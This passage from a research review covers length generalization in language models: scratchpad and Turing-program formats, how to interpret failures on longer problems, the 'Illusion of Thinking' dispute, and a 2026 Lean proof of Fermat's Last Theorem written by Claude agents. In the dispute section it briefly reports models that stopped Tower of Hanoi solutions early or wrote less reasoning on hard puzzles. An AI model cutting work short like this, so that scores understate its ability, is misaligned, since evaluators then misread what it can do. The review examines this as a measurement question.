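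In one test of the inductive scratchpad, a model had to decide whether two points lie on the same loop. The input was a scrambled list of links such as "a leads to x", and the scratchpad followed the links from one of the points. Every problem had 24 points, but the path had 6 steps in training and 12 in the test. With an ordinary scratchpad, the model quickly reached perfect accuracy on the 6-step problems but failed on the 12-step ones. With an inductive scratchpad, it generalized to the longer paths.

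The input stayed the same size, so this comparison isolates the effect of the number of steps unusually well. The ordinary scratchpad gave the model all the information it needed, but the model still had trouble with problems that took more steps than it had seen.

Hiding old states was enough here because each point has only one outgoing link, so the model can use the point's name to find where to look next. Bits and digits have no unique names, so for parity the researchers inserted random spaces into the input and had the scratchpad track each bit's position. They used a similar format for addition. They also tried a second addition format, which put random tokens in the input and shifted the two numbers at each step so that the next digits were always in the same place. This second format generalized further, but its input looked less like an ordinary sum.

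Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, wanted one format for every algorithm. In a Turing Program, each line is a copy of the previous one with a few small changes, like the tape of a Turing machine after each move. This is their format for 4324 + 139, in which the letters a to j stand for the digits 0 to 9 and mark the current column:

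| Text | What the model does |
|---|---|
| 4324+139 | Copies the sum |
| 432e+13j(1,3) | Marks 4 and 9, carries 1 and writes 3 |
| 43c+1d(0,63) | Drops the used digits, marks 2 and 3, and adds the carry to get 6 |
| 4d+b(0,463) | Marks 3 and 1 and writes 4 |
| e+^(0,4463) | Marks the last 4, with nothing left to add to it |
| 4463 | Gives the answer |

Nye and colleagues' 2021 scratchpad also copied the unused digits from line to line, yet it didn't extend reliably from eight digits to nine, so much of the improvement probably comes from other changes. Hou and colleagues trained on numbers of up to 50 digits and used Hard-ALiBi, a position method already known to help with copying. In Hard-ALiBi, some attention heads attend only to the last few tokens, a stricter form of the recency bias that Liu and colleagues used for parity. The other heads can attend further back but have no position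 encoding. At test time, the model could also attend to only about the last 500 tokens, a few lines of a 100-digit sum.

The paper proves that a short RASP program can run most Turing machines this way for a very large number of steps. The program finds its place by searching for the last n tokens, so the proof requires that no sequence of n tokens appears twice. Random digits usually meet this requirement if n is large enough, but a long string of the same digit does not.

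Hou and colleagues tested the claim that the method is universal by training models on ten randomly generated Turing machines. The models were almost perfect on tapes two to three times as long as those in training, but they predicted only one move at a time. Hou and colleagues accept that errors could accumulate over many moves.

### Tags and shared position numbers

Xiao and Liu (2025), in *Generalizing Reasoning Problems to Longer Lengths*, give a condition for checking a format before training. A format is (n, r)-consistent if, at every length, n short stretches of r tokens each are enough to determine each new token without contradiction.

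In 123 + 567, adding the first column gives 0 with a carry of 1. The next digit is 9, because 2 + 6 + 1 = 9. The relevant stretches of text are 123, 567 and the end of the answer so far. All three also occur in 12342 + 45678 at the same stage, but there the next digit is 2, because 4 + 7 + 1 = 12. A model that relied on these stretches would have to learn two different next digits for the same text. Xiao and Liu add a second row of text, with the tag I under one of the digits being added, J under the other and K under the place for the result. The tags move one column to the left at each step, so identical tagged stretches always give the same result.

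They proved that some transformer can solve problems written in a consistent format at every length, though not that training will find it. In their experiments, the tagged format for addition gave perfect scores on numbers longer than those in training, and the untagged one failed. The format may not explain the whole difference, because the model for the tagged format had six layers instead of three, and some of its layers could attend only to nearby tokens. Multiplication took 11 rows and division 12, and division fell slightly short of 100% in some tests. The other tasks also had some errors on still longer problems.

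Xiao and Liu also argue that changing the position encoding can't guarantee success, because there will always be positions the model wasn't trained on. They are right that it's no guarantee, but random starting positions can train a model on high position numbers, as they did in Cho and colleagues' work.

Cho and colleagues gave related digits the same position number, a method called position coupling. To use it, someone must know in advance which tokens belong together. In variable assignment, the line the model needs next depends on the contents of the program, so assigning the numbers beforehand would solve part of the problem for the model. Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*, instead trained the model to predict the position number along with each token. This generalized well to programs up to three times the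 training length. The programs only passed values from one variable to another, and the answer was always two to five assignments away. Longer programs therefore gave the model more lines to search but did not require a longer chain of steps.

Their theory is that a model can generalize if each new token depends on a small, fixed number of earlier ones. They tested this on parity with scratchpads that recorded the state after every bit, or after every second, third or fourth bit. All four versions were nearly perfect on the training lengths, but the more often the model recorded the state, the better it did on longer strings. Using fewer inputs at each step evidently mattered more than writing fewer steps, since the shortest scratchpad should have done best if each token carried the same risk of error.

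The same limit appeared without a scratchpad, in a version of parity where labels mark the few relevant bits. Models trained on inputs of 20 to 50 tokens, with up to eight relevant bits, were nearly perfect on inputs of up to 500 tokens. When inputs had more relevant bits than in training, accuracy fell quickly, even on short inputs.

### How much design each format took

The next table compares the lengths that these formats reached and what people had to design for each task.

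| Format | Task | Longest in training | Longest with good results | Designed for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and a running sign | Parity | 40 bits | 50 bits | Labels, and steps for the ones only |
| Inductive scratchpad | Parity | 30 bits | 50 to 55 bits | Random spaces and tracked positions |
| Inductive scratchpad | Addition | 10 digits | 18 digits | Random spaces and tracked positions |
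| Inductive scratchpad | Addition | 4 digits | 26 digits | Random tokens and shifted numbers |
| Turing Program | Addition | 50 digits | 100 digits (98% correct) | The changes to make on each line |
| Turing Program | Multiplication by a 3-digit number | 50 digits | 100 digits (97% correct) | The changes to make on each line |
| Tagged steps | Parity | 7 bits | 99 bits (100% correct) | One extra row of tags |
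| Tagged steps | Addition | 7 digits | 20 digits (100% correct) | One extra row of tags |
| Tagged steps | Multiplication | 5 digits | 10 digits (100% correct) | Ten extra rows of tags |

The methods can't be ranked fairly from these figures, because the models, training data and tests differed. The test sets for tagged steps also included short problems, and results for inductive scratchpads and Turing Programs varied a good deal between training runs. But with every method, models solved problems longer than their training examples on tasks where earlier scratchpads had failed.

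All the successful formats made the next relevant token easier to find. Tagged parity is an extreme case, since two neighbouring positions determine each new entry. For most formats, people still had to do part of this work. Turing Programs need less new design for each task, but Hou and colleagues say the steps can be very long and cumbersome and may not be useful in real applications. Xiao and Liu outline an automatic way to make a format consistent, but it takes too much computation to be practical.

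## What failure on longer problems can and cannot show

Changing the step format could turn a model that failed on longer problems into one that solved them, sometimes without any change to its weights. A failure on its own is therefore hard to interpret. Even so, several studies took such failures as evidence that the models had not learned the algorithm. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

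1. A model that had learned the algorithm for a task would solve long problems as well as short ones.
2. The models solve short problems but not long ones.
3. Therefore, the models have not learned the algorithm.

If a model that had learned the algorithm would solve longer problems, then a model that fails on them has not learned it. Checking whether a model failed is usually easy, although a few tests have had wrong answer keys or puzzles with no solution. The claim that a model that had learned the algorithm would succeed is harder to defend. Anil and colleagues write only that learning an algorithm can "in principle" let a model extrapolate to problems of any length, but the conclusion follows only if the model would do so in practice.

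### The case for the argument

The best evidence for the argument is where the failures began. When Qian and colleagues trained T5 on longer sums, for instance, the length at which it began to fail increased with the training range. If a model had learned the procedure and only made slips in carrying it out, there would be no obvious reason for its failures to start just where its training data ended.

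Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, made a similar argument based on how common a number is rather than problem length. A model that had learned to multiply should do about as well on 23 × 18 as on 24 × 18, even if 24 appears more often in its training text. They tested three open models trained on the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of public text in which they could count how often each number appeared.

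The multiplication problems paired a number below 100 with a number from 1 to 50. Razeghi and colleagues ranked the problems by how common the first number was and calculated

performance gap = accuracy on the most common tenth − accuracy on the least common tenth

GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, got 35.9% of the multiplications right with two examples in the prompt, and the accuracy gap between common and rare numbers was 77.6 percentage points. For addition, its accuracy was 88.2% and the gap was 16.8 points. Yet even the "rare" numbers had appeared in the Pile on the order of millions of times.

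The result also weakens Brown and colleagues' argument that GPT-3 was calculating. They relied partly on finding few of their test sums in its training data, but Razeghi and colleagues point out that searching for whole sums misses simpler influences, such as how often a single number appears.

Comparing problems of similar length avoids some of the weaknesses of tests that vary length. Multiplying by 23 takes about as many steps as multiplying by 24, and the answers are about as long, but GPT-J's accuracy on the two differed by more than 20 percentage points. Neither a limit on output nor a build-up of errors over many steps explains that difference.

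However, common numbers tend to be small or round, and multiplying by 10 or 20 is easier by any method. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and accept that they may have missed such factors. Their models also answered directly, so the result does not show whether written steps would have narrowed the gap.

### Other reasons a model might fail

A person who knows long multiplication may well get a 20-digit product wrong. Language models can also fail on longer problems for reasons other than lacking the algorithm, and each reason should produce a different pattern of mistakes.

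| Explanation | Mistakes to expect | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable execution | Scattered slips at a fairly steady rate | LaMDA, fine-tuned on coin flips with exemplars |
| Output limits | Correct work that breaks off near the limit | Gemini 4 Argon on many 1,000-digit sums |
| Ambiguous instructions | Mistakes that become rarer when the prompt spells out the rule | code-davinci-002 on long additions |
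| A procedure that works only over a range | Mistakes even in early steps once a problem is outside the range | LaMDA, fine-tuned on parity scratchpads |

A model that fails because it makes slips, runs out of room or gets a confusing prompt may still have learned the right procedure. If its procedure works only over a limited range of problem lengths, the argument's conclusion is correct, because the model hasn't learned the general algorithm. But it may still have learned more than a collection of surface patterns. A pocket calculator with an eight-digit display can't add ten-digit numbers, yet it follows a procedure for addition.

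Mistakes don't always fit one explanation. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Seven disks take at least 127 moves. Qwen3-4B, answering without a separate reasoning stage, made 22 correct moves and then tried to put disk 5 on disk 3. It kept making invalid moves and stopped at move 63, writing that all the disks had reached the last peg.

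The model may have lost track of the disks, as the first illegal move suggests, or it may have been reproducing the outline of a familiar solution, since 63 is exactly the number of moves a six-disk puzzle needs. One run isn't enough to tell which happened.

### What people made of the failures in 2023

In a November 2023 blog post, Dziri and colleagues repeated their view that generating text one word at a time is a fundamental obstacle to solving problems with many steps. They didn't object to shortcuts themselves, which people also use, but thought language models seem to lack people's ability to tell when a shortcut is appropriate. They recommended using transformers where an approximate answer is good enough, or combining them with separate planning modules. Alexis Gallagher of Answer.AI drew a more limited conclusion in July 2024, writing that the models are often "just" matching patterns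 but that it was unclear whether they were thinking.

Others thought GPT-4 had the necessary knowledge but failed to use it. *GPT-4 Multiplication Competition*, posted on the forum LessWrong within weeks of the model's release in March 2023, says that GPT-4 perfectly understands Karatsuba multiplication, a fast method for large numbers, and can consistently multiply two-digit numbers, but "hasn't connected those dots". The post asks readers for the shortest prompt that would get GPT-4 to multiply six-digit numbers with over 75% accuracy. One suggested prompt seemed to work on an example, but a shortened version failed.

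It may be too strong to say that GPT-4 "understands" Karatsuba multiplication, because it could have learned to describe the method from the many explanations in its training text without being able to carry it out. But if a better prompt was enough to get the right answers, the model must have had the basic skills.

Bob (2023), in *ChatGPT (4) can do 3-digit multiplication*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, described trying to teach the model as one might teach a person. He got it to multiply three-digit numbers but not four-digit ones. He originally included "but not 4-digit multiplication" in the title, but removed it when he realized he had shown only that his own prompt didn't work for four-digit numbers.

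His caution is right for any test that relies on a prompt. It applies less to fine-tuned models, because they still failed on longer problems after training on up to about two million examples of the task.

*Goat* (2023) offers another explanation, that many models split numbers into tokens inconsistently. It reports that a fine-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA did better than GPT-4 at arithmetic, and attributes this to LLaMA splitting numbers consistently. The model still had great difficulty answering large multiplication and division problems directly, so its developers broke them into simpler tasks that it could learn.

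Splitting numbers into tokens inconsistently probably made arithmetic harder, but it can't explain all the failures. Nye and colleagues gave each digit its own token, and their models still made mistakes on nine- and ten-digit sums.

### Whether success proves an algorithm

When a model does solve longer problems, it may have had help from its training text. Thomas Miconi (2023) raised this possibility about the algorithmic prompts of Zhou and colleagues. Many web pages explain addition, subtraction and multiplication, so the model might not have learned the procedures from the prompt alone. Miconi proposed testing models with a prompt that teaches a bizarre arithmetic operation he invented. A model that could extend this operation to longer numbers would have to rely much more on the prompt.

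A model can also generalize perfectly by using a trick. Razeghi and colleagues tested GPT-J on converting decades into years. With 16 exemplars, the model got every answer right, for rare numbers as well as common ones. They thought this was probably because the task only requires adding a 0 to the end of the number.

A model can multiply a whole number by ten by adding a 0 to the end. This is a simple change to the text, but it works for whole numbers of any length, so a model that used it would also pass a test on longer numbers. So a surface pattern can also be a correct algorithm. Length generalization depends on whether the pattern stays correct as the problem grows.

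Razeghi and colleagues thought that a gap of zero might be necessary for claiming that a model reasons but was probably not sufficient, partly because "reasoning" has no clear definition. Roughly the same is true of success on longer problems. It rules out a table of answers for short problems and makes a shortcut tied to the training lengths unlikely. But many procedures could produce the same answers, and some fail on inputs that nobody has tested. For example, the Qwen models that Rivadeneira Quintero modified got every random 30-digit test sum right but could fail when several columns in a row each added up to 9.

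### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) made the argument from failure again, this time about models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. It tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles, each at increasing sizes. The puzzles were the Tower of Hanoi, Blocksworld, Checker Jumping (red and blue checkers swap sides) and River Crossing (actors and their agents share a small boat). Each model made 25 attempts at each size, and a program checked every move.

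The reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones on the easiest puzzles and often did worse. They did better on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to about zero. As the puzzles neared the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had not developed generalizable problem-solving abilities, and that current methods might face fundamental barriers.

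Lawsen (2025) replied within days, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, that the results mostly reflected the design of the tests. (Lawsen credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing.) One of the objections, that the original study had counted unsolvable River Crossing puzzles as failures, was indisputable. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs of actors and agents if the boat holds three people.

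Shojaee and colleagues later limited this puzzle to fewer than six pairs. Their main finding about it still holds, because the models mostly failed from three pairs on, and the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves.

Lawsen also argued that a Tower of Hanoi solution could be too long to write out. A puzzle with N disks needs at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, and each move takes about ten tokens. The next table combines these estimates with the results for models that could write up to 64,000 tokens.

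| Disks | Fewest moves | Approximate tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | First error typically around move 40 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | First error typically around move 100 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first error came before move 50 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Complete list too long to write |

The token limit would have made puzzles with 13 or more disks impossible, and the revised study leaves those out. The limit doesn't explain the failures on eight disks, where the list of moves needs only a small fraction of the available tokens. Lawsen accepts that most models failed well before the limit and suggests that they chose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continues and that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. But a model that only cut its list short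 should make no illegal moves before stopping, and the models in the study typically made an error long before the end of the solution.

The drop in the amount of reasoning could have a similar cause. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) suggests that the models may have implicitly recognized they couldn't finish and made less effort. If so, they might have got further on large puzzles by working steadily than their scores indicate, but no score can confirm this.

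A constant chance of error per move doesn't explain the results either. If Claude's "nearly perfect" score on five disks was 95%, then with the same chance of error per move it should have solved about two-thirds of the eight-disk puzzles, but almost none of the eight-disk solutions in its reasoning were correct. Something about the larger puzzles must have made each move less reliable.

Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out another source of error, the randomness with which a model normally chooses its next token. They removed this randomness from DeepSeek-R1, and it still failed on eight-disk puzzles. It did slightly better with the randomness, solving 18.2% of them. Random choices therefore weren't the main cause, but a model without them can still make mistakes by ranking a wrong move above the right one.

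In their most important test, Shojaee and colleagues gave the models the solution algorithm in the prompt. The models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes as they had without it, on both the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. The researchers found this surprising because carrying out a known method should take much less work than discovering one.

The test makes ambiguous instructions an unlikely explanation. But it doesn't show that the models didn't know the algorithm, because a model that knew it but had trouble carrying it out would also gain nothing from reading it again. The result is better evidence that the models carried out the algorithm unreliably than that they didn't know it.

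Lawsen's own experiment supports this distinction. Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a precise figure. Lawsen goes too far in taking this as evidence that their reasoning was intact, because programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common in textbooks and online, and a model can write one without tracking any disks.

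The two sides were therefore partly arguing about different abilities. Lawsen showed that the models could state the algorithm, and Shojaee and colleagues showed that they couldn't carry it out by hand over hundreds of moves. Whether the models had "learned the algorithm" depends on which of these abilities the phrase refers to.

Shojaee and colleagues also noticed that Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. They thought this was probably because large River Crossing puzzles are rare online, an explanation much like that of Razeghi and colleagues. The experiment can't distinguish this from another possible reason, which is that River Crossing requires choosing among many possible boatloads, while the standard Tower of Hanoi method determines every move.

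Later results, such as Gemini 3 Pro's long Blocksworld plans, make the claim of fundamental barriers hard to defend. The 2025 scores measured what those models could do but did not predict well what their successors would do a year later.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, published two months after *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested the argument in a more controlled setting. The researchers trained language models from scratch in an artificial environment called DataAlchemy, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. The models' reasoning broke down when the task, the length of the problem or the format of the question moved beyond the training data. The paper concludes that chain of thought reproduces the kinds of reasoning seen in training, and it calls the appearance of more general reasoning a "brittle mirage".

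Complete control over the training data is an advantage, because nobody can say exactly what GPT-4 or Claude was trained on. But it also makes the results harder to apply to large models. Qwen3-4B, which had extensive earlier training, solved letter problems three times as long as those in its fine-tuning data. The paper is strong evidence that models can learn to write plausible steps that don't generalize, but much weaker evidence that all chains of thought are like that.

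### Easy questions and long proofs in 2026

Recent models still make mistakes that don't come from a lack of ability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the answers right on a single try, and with four tries they could solve every group. But when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants, their average score fell to 85.8%.

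A model that gets a question right on one try and wrong on the next must in some sense be able to answer it. Models do this even on short problems, so a single wrong answer to a long one is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. These figures may not apply to arithmetic or puzzles, because visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers and the researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong.

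Small lapses would ruin a long argument if nothing caught them. If a proof depended on 29,500 intermediate theorems, each with a 0.1% chance of containing an undetected error, the chance that all were correct would be less than one in a trillion. In September 2026, Anthropic published a proof of about that size, the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of Claude agents wrote its 13 million lines for the proof-checking program Lean in 11 days.

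Lean made this possible by checking every step, so an agent could catch a wrong proof and try again before anything else depended on it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the finished proof has no gaps and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. A separate program confirmed that the agents had proved the right statement. The agents produced about six billion tokens, or more than 450 per line of the proof, so much of their output must have been reasoning and failed attempts.

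The agents also needed help keeping track of their work. In the first attempts, they made some progress but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, helped build. Prove2Me keeps a graph of the theorems and their dependencies, which the agents used to decide what to prove next. This graph is a far more elaborate version of the cursor that Qian and colleagues gave GPT-3. In both cases, an outside program stores the place the model would otherwise lose.

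The agents also worked from an existing plan, a simplified version of the proof that Andrew Wiles published in 1995, and a researcher occasionally gave them high-level instructions. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who leads a project to do the same work by hand, told The Next Web, in *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, that the result shows a great deal about what formalization can now do but nothing about mathematics.

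The proof is strong evidence that language models can combine thousands of dependent steps into a correct whole, but it doesn't show that they could do so unaided. Lean checked the steps, so a model could make thousands of mistakes and still produce a correct proof. The addition problems and puzzles in earlier studies allowed no outside check, so a single uncorrected slip could spoil the answer. The proof is also not a test of length generalization in the original sense, because proving theorems doesn't mean repeating one fixed procedure.
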